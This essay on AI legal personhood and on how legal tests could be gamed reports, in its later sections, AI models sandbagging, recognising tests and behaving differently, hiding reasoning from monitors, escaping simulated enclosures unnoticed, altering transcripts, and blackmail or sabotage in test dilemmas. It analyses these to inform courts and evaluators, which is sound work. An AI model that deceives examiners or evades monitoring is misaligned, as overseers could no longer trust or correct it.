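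Ehrett (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Theories of Personhood*, thinks lawyers could make a plausible argument for AI personhood by analogy with corporate rights. Solum had already objected that a company's rights may simply stand in for those of its shareholders, who lose money if the state takes its property. An AI has no shareholders, and if it has an owner, the owner can sue in his own name.

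### Chimpanzees, elephants and infants

Courts have more often discussed capacities in cases about animals. The Nonhuman Rights Project, a campaign group, asked New York's courts to free Tommy, a chimpanzee, and later Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. It used habeas corpus, a procedure for challenging unlawful detention. In *Lavery* (2014), an appeals court rejected the claim for Tommy because chimpanzees "cannot bear any legal duties". The state's highest court reasoned similarly about Happy in *Breheny* (2022).

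One objection is that infants and people in comas can't bear legal duties either, yet they are legal persons. Other people act for them, and an elephant could have a human representative too. Kurki also reports that a legal person is usually defined as a being that holds rights "and/or" duties, so a being with rights alone could qualify.

The court in *Breheny* anticipated this objection. It wrote that animals can take on duties "neither individually nor collectively", whereas the human species can. This reasoning protects infants' rights, but only by judging infants on what other people can do. If courts also judged AI systems by their kind, someone would have to define that kind. A spam filter and a model that proves theorems are both AI, and if they were grouped together, the model would probably be denied rights because of what the spam filter cannot do.

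The New York reasoning is still more promising for AI than for animals. An AI agent might be able to follow rules and pay its debts, which no elephant can do. A court that made the ability to bear duties a condition of having rights could give rights to a bookkeeping program that feels nothing while refusing them to an elephant that suffers in captivity. That condition would make sense for the right to make contracts, because the other party needs someone who will keep the bargain, but it makes much less sense for a right against detention, which exists for the benefit of whoever is detained.

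### Which part of the system takes the test

A judge who wanted to test an AI would have to decide what to test. Suppose a village hall uses an AI agent called Clerk to take bookings, and Clerk asks for the right to hold a bank account in its own name. It runs on a language model that thousands of other businesses also use. There are at least four things that could be the legal person:

| Candidate | What it is | Problem if it held the account |
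|---|---|---|
| The weights | The numbers that training produced, which every copy of the model shares | Thousands of other businesses' agents would share the account and its debts |
| One running copy | The program at work in a single session | It might be gone before anyone could sue it |
| The persona | The character called Clerk | Another model could play the same character, and new instructions could change it |
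| The deployed product | The model together with its instructions, saved memory and tools | The supplier could replace any part of it, including the model that passed the test |

A reader of the LessWrong series raised this difficulty, pointing out that a company can change its name, owners and staff and still be identifiable as the same company, while current AI systems have nothing comparable. The author replied that the person would probably be some combination of the weights, the persona and the text the model is working from. The author also compared a model that forgets its promises to an elderly woman who sold her house in a lucid moment, a sale that a court later set aside.

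Copying causes a separate problem. If someone copies Clerk and both copies ask for the money, the bank can't tell which one opened the account. The author proposes giving each system a unique identifier when it is created, and granting few or no rights to systems without one. The bank could then tell which Clerk was registered, as long as nobody could copy the identifier too.

The deployed product seems the best candidate for holding property and making contracts. A public register could record its identifier, the model it uses and where it keeps its memory, much as a companies register records directors. But Clerk would have become a legal person by passing a test, and it passed because of its model, so somebody would have to test it again each time the supplier installed a new one. A company doesn't need to be retested when it replaces its managers, because its legal personality never depended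 on their abilities.

The product is a much worse candidate for rights that protect the AI itself. If anything in the system could suffer, it would presumably be the model or one of its running copies rather than a registered trade name. The law might therefore need to treat one entity as the owner of the AI's bank account and another as the holder of a right not to be deleted.

### What a sanction would reach

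Suppose Clerk becomes a legal person and double-books a wedding, and a court orders it to pay the couple £6,000. It has no savings, and the prospect of bankruptcy won't deter it unless its training or instructions make it try to avoid losing money.

Insurance could deal with the first problem. Solum suggested that an AI trustee might buy liability insurance, perhaps for less than a human trustee would pay. If agents like Clerk each caused one such claim every 200 years on average, the insurer would need £30 a year per agent to cover the claims, plus its costs and profit. But the village hall could buy the same policy, so the couple could get their money without anyone making Clerk a legal person. Solum also noted that insurance may not be available for intentional wrongdoing.

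The law could instead require every registered AI to hold some capital. A reserve of £10,000 would be enough for the wedding, but it would cover very little of the damage if Clerk left the heating on and burned down the hall. Suppliers would also be tempted to give their riskiest work to AI persons that held only the minimum capital. The system would therefore probably need both compulsory insurance and a way to make the supplier pay when the reserve was too small.

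Deterrence is harder. One reason the Law Commission lists for AI personality is that liability might give AI systems themselves an incentive to develop safely. Experimenters could test whether a particular system responds to that incentive. For example, they could run Clerk many times in a simulation, with and without a fine for double-booking, and see whether it made fewer mistakes when it expected to pay. If the fine made no difference, a court would have little reason to impose one. Even if the fine worked, retraining the system might well be cheaper and more reliable than taking it to court.

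Solum put much of this problem aside because he was imagining a program that was incapable of stealing, but he added in a footnote that a sufficiently intelligent AI might commit a crime on its own initiative. The attacks by AI agents in July 2026 make the footnote look more important than the main argument. He also doubted that a program could deserve punishment, or that the public would learn anything about a trustee's responsibilities from seeing a program switched off.

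Courts sometimes proceed against things. In maritime law, a ship can be the defendant, and a court can seize it and sell it to pay a debt. This works because ships are valuable and their owners want them back. Seizing an AI's servers might work similarly if the AI had an owner who needed them. Deleting one copy of the AI would achieve much less if the supplier had others.

A court could also order a dangerous system to stop operating, which would protect the public whether or not the system cared. But courts can make that order against the company that runs it. Most sanctions likely to work on an AI either put pressure on people or stop the machine, and neither requires the machine to be a legal person. Legal personality would add more if an AI had assets but no owner.

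### A company without members

An AI might be able to get into that position without any new law. Bayern (2017), in *The Implications of Modern Business–Entity Law for the Regulation of Autonomous Systems*, describes a way to do it with an American limited liability company, a flexible type of business whose owners are called members:

1. Someone sets up a company and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
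3. She transfers the program to the company and then withdraws.

The company is still a legal person, so it can own property, make contracts and sue. Because the program controls the company, in practice the program has many of the same powers.

A model statute for these companies could prevent this, because it dissolves a company that has had no members for 90 consecutive days. Bayern's solution is to set up two companies with the same operating agreement and make each a member of the other before the founder leaves. Each company then has one member, though neither has a human member. He also argues that only one state would have to allow the arrangement, because other states normally accept the internal rules of a company formed elsewhere.

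This arrangement solves some of the problems with Clerk. The company has a name, a registration and perhaps a bank account, so a creditor knows whom to sue and what to seize. A court might also be able to dissolve the company if it misbehaved. Even if the program changed completely, it would still be clear who owed the money.

But nobody tests the program. Bayern argues that an agreement can give legal effect to the output of any algorithm, which would include one that decides by rolling dice. A program that would fail every requirement in the LessWrong series could therefore control as much property as one that would meet them all.

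The arrangement also does not protect an AI that deserves protection for its own sake. An AI that ran such a company would be the company's property. It could sue a customer on the company's behalf over an unpaid bill, but it would have no right of its own to object if a court sold it to another company.

### Where the law stands

Governments have shown little interest in granting AI legal personality. Saudi Arabia announced in 2017 that it had given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but some commentators thought this was for publicity. In the same year, the European Parliament raised the possibility of a new legal category for robots. A group of experts replied in an open letter that legal personality for robots would be ethically and legally inappropriate. The Law Commission says that no further steps followed.

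The Law Commission's 2025 discussion paper makes no proposals for reform. The Commission mentions autonomy, awareness and intentionality as features that theorists have suggested as a threshold for holding rights and duties, and says the difficult question is where to draw the line. It also says it isn't clear that any current AI system is advanced enough, but expects the option to receive more attention as the technology improves.

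Several American states have instead banned AI personhood. *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion essay by Tony Rost in The Regulatory Review, lists bans in Idaho (2022), North Dakota (2023) and Utah (2024). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, but *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations* (Eger, 2026) reports that most of the state's AI bills stalled during the session. It is unclear whether Tennessee has a ban. AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed one in April, but Rost still listed the bill as pending in June.

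Some of the bills go further than denying legal status. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient and bar them from personhood. It may not pass, since Trau (2026), in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends*, reported in November that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for regulating AI. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1769* would make a similar declaration and prevent an AI from being anyone's spouse. Missouri, Washington and South Carolina have also considered bills that copy Utah's list of 11 kinds of things that can't be persons, which includes AI, the weather and astronomical objects.

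Rost mainly objects that these laws close the question permanently, because none has an expiry date or provides for a scientific review. That overstates the problem, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes. But an expiry date would force lawmakers to reconsider the question, and a survey Rost cites gives some reason to think they should. The median estimate among the 582 AI researchers surveyed was a 25 to 30% chance that AI systems will have some form of inner experience within ten years.

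His complaint is stronger against the declarations about sentience than against the bans on personhood, because a legislature can decide who may own property but can't make an AI nonsentient by passing a law. Supporters of the bills mostly want to stop companies from blaming their software for accidents, and a ban on personhood is enough to do that. Oklahoma's sponsor gave this reason, but Ohio's sponsor relied on the belief that human beings are made in the image of God.

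The Nonhuman Rights Project has challenged Utah's law, arguing that it violates the separation of powers. The case was still pending in June 2026. If the challenge fails, Utah's courts will not be able to recognise an AI as a person, however well it performs on a test of capacity. Such a ban might not affect Bayern's companies, because the legal person is the company and the AI only directs its actions.

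## Whether the tests can be gamed, by machines and by people

If a state let AI systems earn rights by passing a test, their suppliers would have a reason to make sure they passed. Much of the disagreement about AI and legal tests is over whether anyone could stop suppliers from doing this. Ayres and Balkin's objective standards leave little to fake, because they don't depend on what a machine knows or wants. Anyone who wants to test a machine for understanding or intent has to explain how the test would detect an imitation.

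### How courts catch people who fake

Courts have long dealt with people who pretend to be ill. Suppose a man accused of robbing a jeweller's shop claims not to remember the robbery. A psychologist writes 50 questions about it, each with two equally plausible answers, such as whether the alarm box was red or blue. If the man really remembers nothing, he can only guess and should get about 25 right. If he gets far fewer, he probably knows the answers and is avoiding them.

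The chance that a guesser gets k or fewer right is the number of answer sheets with at most k correct answers, divided by the number of all possible answer sheets:

P(X ≤ k) = [C(50,0) + C(50,1) + … + C(50,k)] / 2^50

Here C(50,k) is the number of ways to choose which k questions he gets right.

| Correct answers out of 50 | Chance that a guesser does this badly or worse |
|---|---|
| 20 | 10.1% |
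| 18 | 3.2% |
| 15 | 0.33% |
| 12 | 0.015% |

Suppose 1,000 defendants take such a test, 100 of them are faking, and half of the fakers score 15 or less. About three of the 900 honest defendants will score that low by chance. So 50 of the 53 people with very low scores are faking, which makes a very low score strong evidence of faking. But the other 50 fakers go undetected, so an ordinary score is only weak evidence of honesty.

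The calculation assumes that the two answers are equally plausible. If the alarm box was blue but most people would guess red, an honest man could do worse than chance. The psychologist should therefore first try the questions on people who know nothing about the robbery.

To detect feigned mental illness, psychologists often use structured interviews, such as the Structured Interview of Reported Symptoms. The interviewer asks about real symptoms, but also about symptoms that real patients rarely have, or rarely have together. People who are faking tend to claim too many of these rare symptoms and combinations, because they don't know what the illness is normally like.

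Lawyers also use cross-examination, which makes a liar keep a false story consistent under pressure, and independent evidence, which is often more effective in the end. Vincent Gigante, the head of a New York Mafia family, used to wander around Greenwich Village in a bathrobe, and several psychiatrists thought he was mentally ill. Former mobsters testified that he had been lucid when discussing business, and a judge found him fit for trial. In 2003 he admitted that he had been pretending.

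### Safeguards that rest on human limits

The arithmetic of guessing also applies to language models. If a model got 12 out of 50 on a two-choice test, where guessing would average 25, something in it would almost certainly be telling right answers from wrong ones. Engineers already worry about models that deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. But these tests usually catch people because they get too many answers wrong, and there is no reason to expect a capable model to make the same mistake. A very low score also wouldn't show why the model avoided the right answers, since its training might have rewarded wrong ones by accident.

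Structured interviews depend even more on a human weakness, which is not knowing what illness looks like. A language model has probably been trained on psychiatry textbooks, and perhaps on descriptions of the interviews too.

Cross-examination relies on witnesses forgetting what they said and getting nervous. A model can reread all its earlier answers before giving the next one, and it has no reason to be nervous. It may also contradict itself simply because its words are chosen partly at random, so a contradiction doesn't necessarily show that anything is wrong. However, unlike a barrister questioning a witness, an examiner can put the same question to 1,000 fresh copies of the model, none of which has seen the others' answers, and change one detail at a time. If the model's explanation of its conduct changes whenever the examiner changes an irrelevant detail, the explanation deserves little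 weight.

Corroboration depends on a record that the suspect can't alter, not on human limits. A bank's records, for example, are good evidence against a fraudster because the bank keeps them. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, writes that AI agents still seem fairly bad at hiding misconduct, and that recent incidents left a great deal of evidence in logs and written reasoning. Rein nevertheless wants investigators to treat whatever an agent writes as untrustworthy, and to protect the systems that record it. There is some reason for this caution, since according to Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, METR found that agents in the July 2026 break-in had successfully altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale.

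### Signs of understanding without the understanding

The philosophers Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews describe a gaming problem in tests for sentience, the capacity to feel. When a crab nurses an injured claw, a biologist can count that as some evidence of pain, because the crab didn't learn the behavior from human writing about pain. A language model was trained on an enormous amount of such writing, so it could describe a toothache convincingly whether or not it felt anything. Its description is therefore very weak evidence of pain.

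The same problem affects remorse and, to some extent, understanding. A model may produce the right words because training rewarded them, without having planned any deception. A man who fakes amnesia, by contrast, has to know what amnesia is, so his performance at least shows that he understands something.

Gaming is less of a problem when the test involves doing a task rather than describing it, because faking a correct proof is little different from producing one. To find out whether an agent understands a flour contract, an examiner should give it unfamiliar contracts with unusual traps and pay less attention to how well it talks about contracts. She also has to keep the answers out of the agent's reach. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which a model taking a web research test worked out which test it was and decrypted the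 answers.

Developers can also train a model specifically to pass a test. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested the model Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime, and it misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which an AI behaved well reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included good reasoning about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of those examples to about 1%.

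However, training on cases like those in the test did not reduce misconduct in separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misconduct harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. A court that saw only the 1% figure would have been badly misled.

Training on examples that looked nothing like the test worked better. In these, a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model improved just as much on the test with about a twenty-eighth as much training text, and it also did better in a separate assessment. This suggests that a good score after training is sometimes genuine. To judge whether it is, an examiner would need to know how closely the training resembled the test, and usually only the developer can tell her. She could keep her questions secret, but the legal standard is public, so anyone can read section 3 of the *Mental Capacity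 Act* and write practice questions for it.

### Machines that recognise the test

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Researchers had found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. Prosecutors had people to charge because engineers had written the software, but a language model may learn to recognise tests without anyone writing a rule for it.

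Models are already fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of both, 746 in all, and asked which was which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. Within each of the three companies' model families they compared, the newest model did best. These figures measure how well models can recognise tests when asked. When nobody asks, a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning, so counting such remarks gives only a lower bound on how often models recognise tests.

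It is less clear whether recognising a test changes how models behave. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' conduct in OpenAI's safety tests with comparable decisions in real use. All six behaved worse in the tests, although most people fear the opposite. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose made a large one. A false description of the purpose moved the results the other way.

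A small experiment on Claude Fable 5.2, one of Anthropic's newest models, gave a more worrying result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempted models to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The result may not conflict with OpenAI's finding, because the added line came close to revealing what the test was for.

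The drop in cheating under observation might itself suggest to a court that the model can tell what its examiners disapprove of and can refrain from it. Lawyers arguing about insanity sometimes use similar reasoning when they ask if the defendant would have done the same with a policeman at his elbow. If he would have stopped, he could probably control himself and knew that others would object. The drop isn't proof, since the extra line might simply have worked as an instruction.

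Good behaviour in a test is hard to interpret. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model because the model so often mentioned being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer Claude models behaved better in repeats of the UK AI Security Institute's July incident, and that the institute and Anthropic disagreed about whether the cause was better training or awareness of the test.

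Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning indicates that it thought the situation was simulated. To interpret good behaviour, an examiner needs evidence from outside a recognisable test, like the road tests that exposed Volkswagen's cheating. An insurer who doubts a claimant's bad back may film him unloading his car. The equivalent for an AI agent is a record of what it does for ordinary customers, though using such a record raises privacy problems, and it may contain few of the situations the examiner cares about.

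### Reasoning that leaves no record

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This text is the closest thing an AI agent has to a diary, and prosecutors would want to use it. But UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than expected.

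According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The earlier models managed only six-minute problems. The report adds that newer models are better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers tell them to, though they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, it says, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

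The institute also told models to try to escape from simulated enclosures while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest enclosure, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. That figure leaves out the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

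Monitoring is still useful, because a model that plans something long and difficult may have to write it down. But a court should be careful about inferring that a model had no plan because its written reasoning doesn't mention one. If a man's diary doesn't mention a robbery, that does little to clear him, and a model that can work through a 40-minute problem without notes could presumably plan a fairly simple fraud without them.

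### Whether to look inside

Engineers can in principle inspect all of a model, unlike a human defendant's brain, because they can copy every number in it. The difficult part is working out what the numbers mean, which researchers call interpretability.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for putting a model's internal activity into words. One copy of the model turns a snapshot of that activity, recorded as numbers, into a short English description. A second copy tries to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the reconstruction is close, so the description has to carry real information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not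 say so. Other methods supported this finding. However, training does not directly reward descriptions for being true or even readable.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that investigations into AI misconduct often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to the question a criminal court asks about a defendant. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has shifted from trying to explain models completely, which has proved difficult, to developing tools that can help with safety soon. Translating models' internal activity into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on it, but the team does not consider such tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe a similar shift at Google DeepMind.

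Like the amnesia test, internal evidence is better at showing that something is wrong than at ruling it out. Neel Nanda, quoted in Henry's *Whatever the Odds* (2026), is optimistic about using it to show that a model has gone wrong, but thinks that a failure to find anything "tells us little". A clean readout would therefore be a weak defence, even though one that contained a plan to deceive a customer could help convict somebody.

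Even if a readout of a model's internal activity shows that it recognised a test, that recognition may not have affected what it did. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) reports Anthropic's attempt to measure this. Internal signs of recognising a test were linked to an actual choice in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. An AI judge decided whether there was a link, and cheema complains that the company hardly estimates how much the behaviour changed or in which direction. An experiment would be more convincing, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes one. Researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity and found that it acted in a test as it did with real users. This is good evidence of a cause, but the researchers had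 trained the model to have the trait they were looking for.

### What the rules of evidence would require

American courts have already had to decide whether to admit brain scans as evidence of truthfulness. In *United States v. Semrau* (2012), a psychologist on trial for health-care fraud offered scans that supposedly showed he was telling the truth. The appeals court upheld the judge's decision to exclude them, partly because nobody knew how often the technique was wrong outside the laboratory. The expert also admitted that he could not tell whether Semrau had been truthful on any particular question.

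A readout from a language model would face similar objections. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party that calls an expert must show that the expert probably used a reliable method and applied it reliably. Judges often consider whether anyone has tested the method and its error rate. Researchers can test readouts on models with known faults, but nobody has measured an error rate in cases where a model has caused real harm, and in those cases the truth is usually in dispute. In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a draft Rule 707, which would apply the same standard to machine output that a party offers without an expert.

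The rule against hearsay, which generally keeps out statements that people made outside court, is less of an obstacle. In 2015 an American appeals court held that a pin Google Earth had automatically placed on a map wasn't hearsay, because no person had made the statement. A court might admit a model's written confession for the same reason, although nobody can put the model on oath. It would be odd to admit the confession more readily than a human witness's statement, since the confession is probably less reliable.

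English courts take a more dangerous shortcut by presuming that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. That presumption helped the Post Office convict hundreds of the people who ran its branches, using accounts from faulty software. If courts applied it to interpretability tools, defendants would have to prove what was wrong with a method that its own inventors don't fully trust.

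Access to the model may matter even more than a test's accuracy. A developer usually has the only copy of the model, the tools to examine it and a strong interest in the test's result. Henry notes that METR could not question the main model in the Hugging Face attack, and that OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. Courts can punish parties who destroy documents, and they could reasonably order a developer to preserve a model after a serious incident and let the other side's expert examine it. O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue in *Suspicious Minds* that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that greater capability does not justify this.

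For now, internal evidence can support outward signs but can't replace them. If an agent opened fake accounts, kept opening them after a warning, and had internal activity that two separate methods translated as a plan to deceive, each piece of evidence would strengthen the others. The readout alone would have much the same weakness as Semrau's scans.

### How people game the tests

People have simpler ways to cheat, and the easiest is not to mention the machine's role. In 2022 Kris Kashtanova registered the copyright in a comic book, *Zarya of the Dawn*, without telling the US Copyright Office that Midjourney had generated the pictures. The Office found out from Kashtanova's social media posts and limited the registration to the text and the arrangement. Kashtanova would probably have kept the whole copyright without those posts.

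Knowingly lying in a copyright application can bring a fine of up to $2,500, and an inventor who makes a wilfully false declaration risks up to five years in prison. But these lies are hard to detect, because a finished picture or recipe rarely shows who thought of it. An applicant with no proof of having conceived an invention can study the AI's answer, write it out in a dated notebook and produce the notebook as evidence years later. Chat records held by the AI's supplier are the best corroboration, if they still exist and a court can get them.

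Another method is token human approval. EU data protection law generally gives people a right not to be subject to important decisions based solely on automated processing, so a company might have an employee click "approve" on whatever the software recommends. European regulators don't accept this unless the employee has the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit agency's automated score can itself count as the automated decision if lenders rely on it heavily.

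The American news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of an automated system, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. Time records like these are useful because a signature doesn't show how long the signer thought about the decision. A regulator could also add some obviously wrong recommendations to the queue and count how many the reviewer catches, as airport security managers do with images of weapons. This would expose reviewers who meant to pay attention but stopped, as well as those who never meant to.

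The most serious way for people to game the tests is to have an AI do what an employee could not lawfully do on purpose. If a manager tells an AI agent to defraud customers, the law can easily hold the manager responsible. In *R v Michael* (1840), a woman gave a nurse poison for her baby and called it medicine. The nurse left it on a shelf, and a small child gave it to the baby. The mother was guilty of murder even though neither the nurse nor the child knew it was poison. An AI agent that follows orders is an even simpler case.

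A cautious manager would ask the agent for higher sales and avoid asking how it gets them. Nils Köbis and colleagues tested something similar in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). People rolled a die and earned more for reporting higher numbers. About 95% were honest when they reported the result themselves. When they could hand the reporting to an AI and set its goal somewhere between accuracy and profit, without having to tell it to lie, only 12 to 16% were honest.

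The experiment used small sums, and managers of real companies have more to lose. Still, the result suggests that vague goals attract people who would not cheat in person. Wilful blindness would cover a manager who strongly suspected fraud and switched off the agent's log, but not one who never thought about it. A duty to check what the agent does would cover both, but it would treat them alike.

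### Which tests are easiest to game

The ranking below runs from easiest to hardest. It is a judgement about current systems and practice, and some neighbouring entries could easily be swapped.

| Test | Main evidence | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Authorship and inventorship | The applicant's own account | Leave out what the AI did |
| 2. Capacity interviews | The subject's answers | Train a model on similar questions |
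| 3. Human review | A signature | Sign without reading |
| 4. An employee's intent or knowledge | Messages and conduct | Give an AI a vague goal and don't look |
| 5. Functional intent | Behaviour in experiments | Behave differently in experiments |
| 6. A company's intent, found in its systems | Months of records | Write good policies and reward people for ignoring them |
| 7. Agreement to a contract | Words and conduct | Very little, since the outward signs are what count |
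| 8. Strict liability | The harm itself | Conceal the harm, or hold no money |

Authorship and inventorship tests are the easiest to game because the person who gains from the claim also supplies the evidence, and officials rarely check it. In most countries no machine can pass these tests, so people do all the gaming. Capacity interviews are almost as easy to game, because they judge a model by its answers, which are exactly what its developers train. Chiappetta and Mahari's scoring test would be similarly easy to game if examiners relied on what a system wrote about its plans, a risk Chiappetta and Mahari concede.

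Human review and an employee's intent are somewhat harder to fake, because time records, messages and the manager's reaction to the first complaint can all contradict the official story. Experiments on functional intent rank higher still, because fluent answers don't help a model pass them. But a model may recognise the experiment, and if models keep getting better at this, the experiments could fall to second place. A company's systems are hard to disguise for long, because the company has to pay and train its staff to do what it really wants.

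A reasonable-care test would fall somewhere between tests of a company's systems and tests of a contract in how easily it can be gamed. The company can't escape liability by showing it lacked intent, but it can train its AI to score well on particular safety tests, and it may be the only party that knows how it got those scores. Strict liability avoids that problem, because the injured customer doesn't have to prove anything about the company's tests. The company's best remaining way to avoid paying damages is to put the agent in a subsidiary with almost no money, which compulsory insurance would largely prevent.
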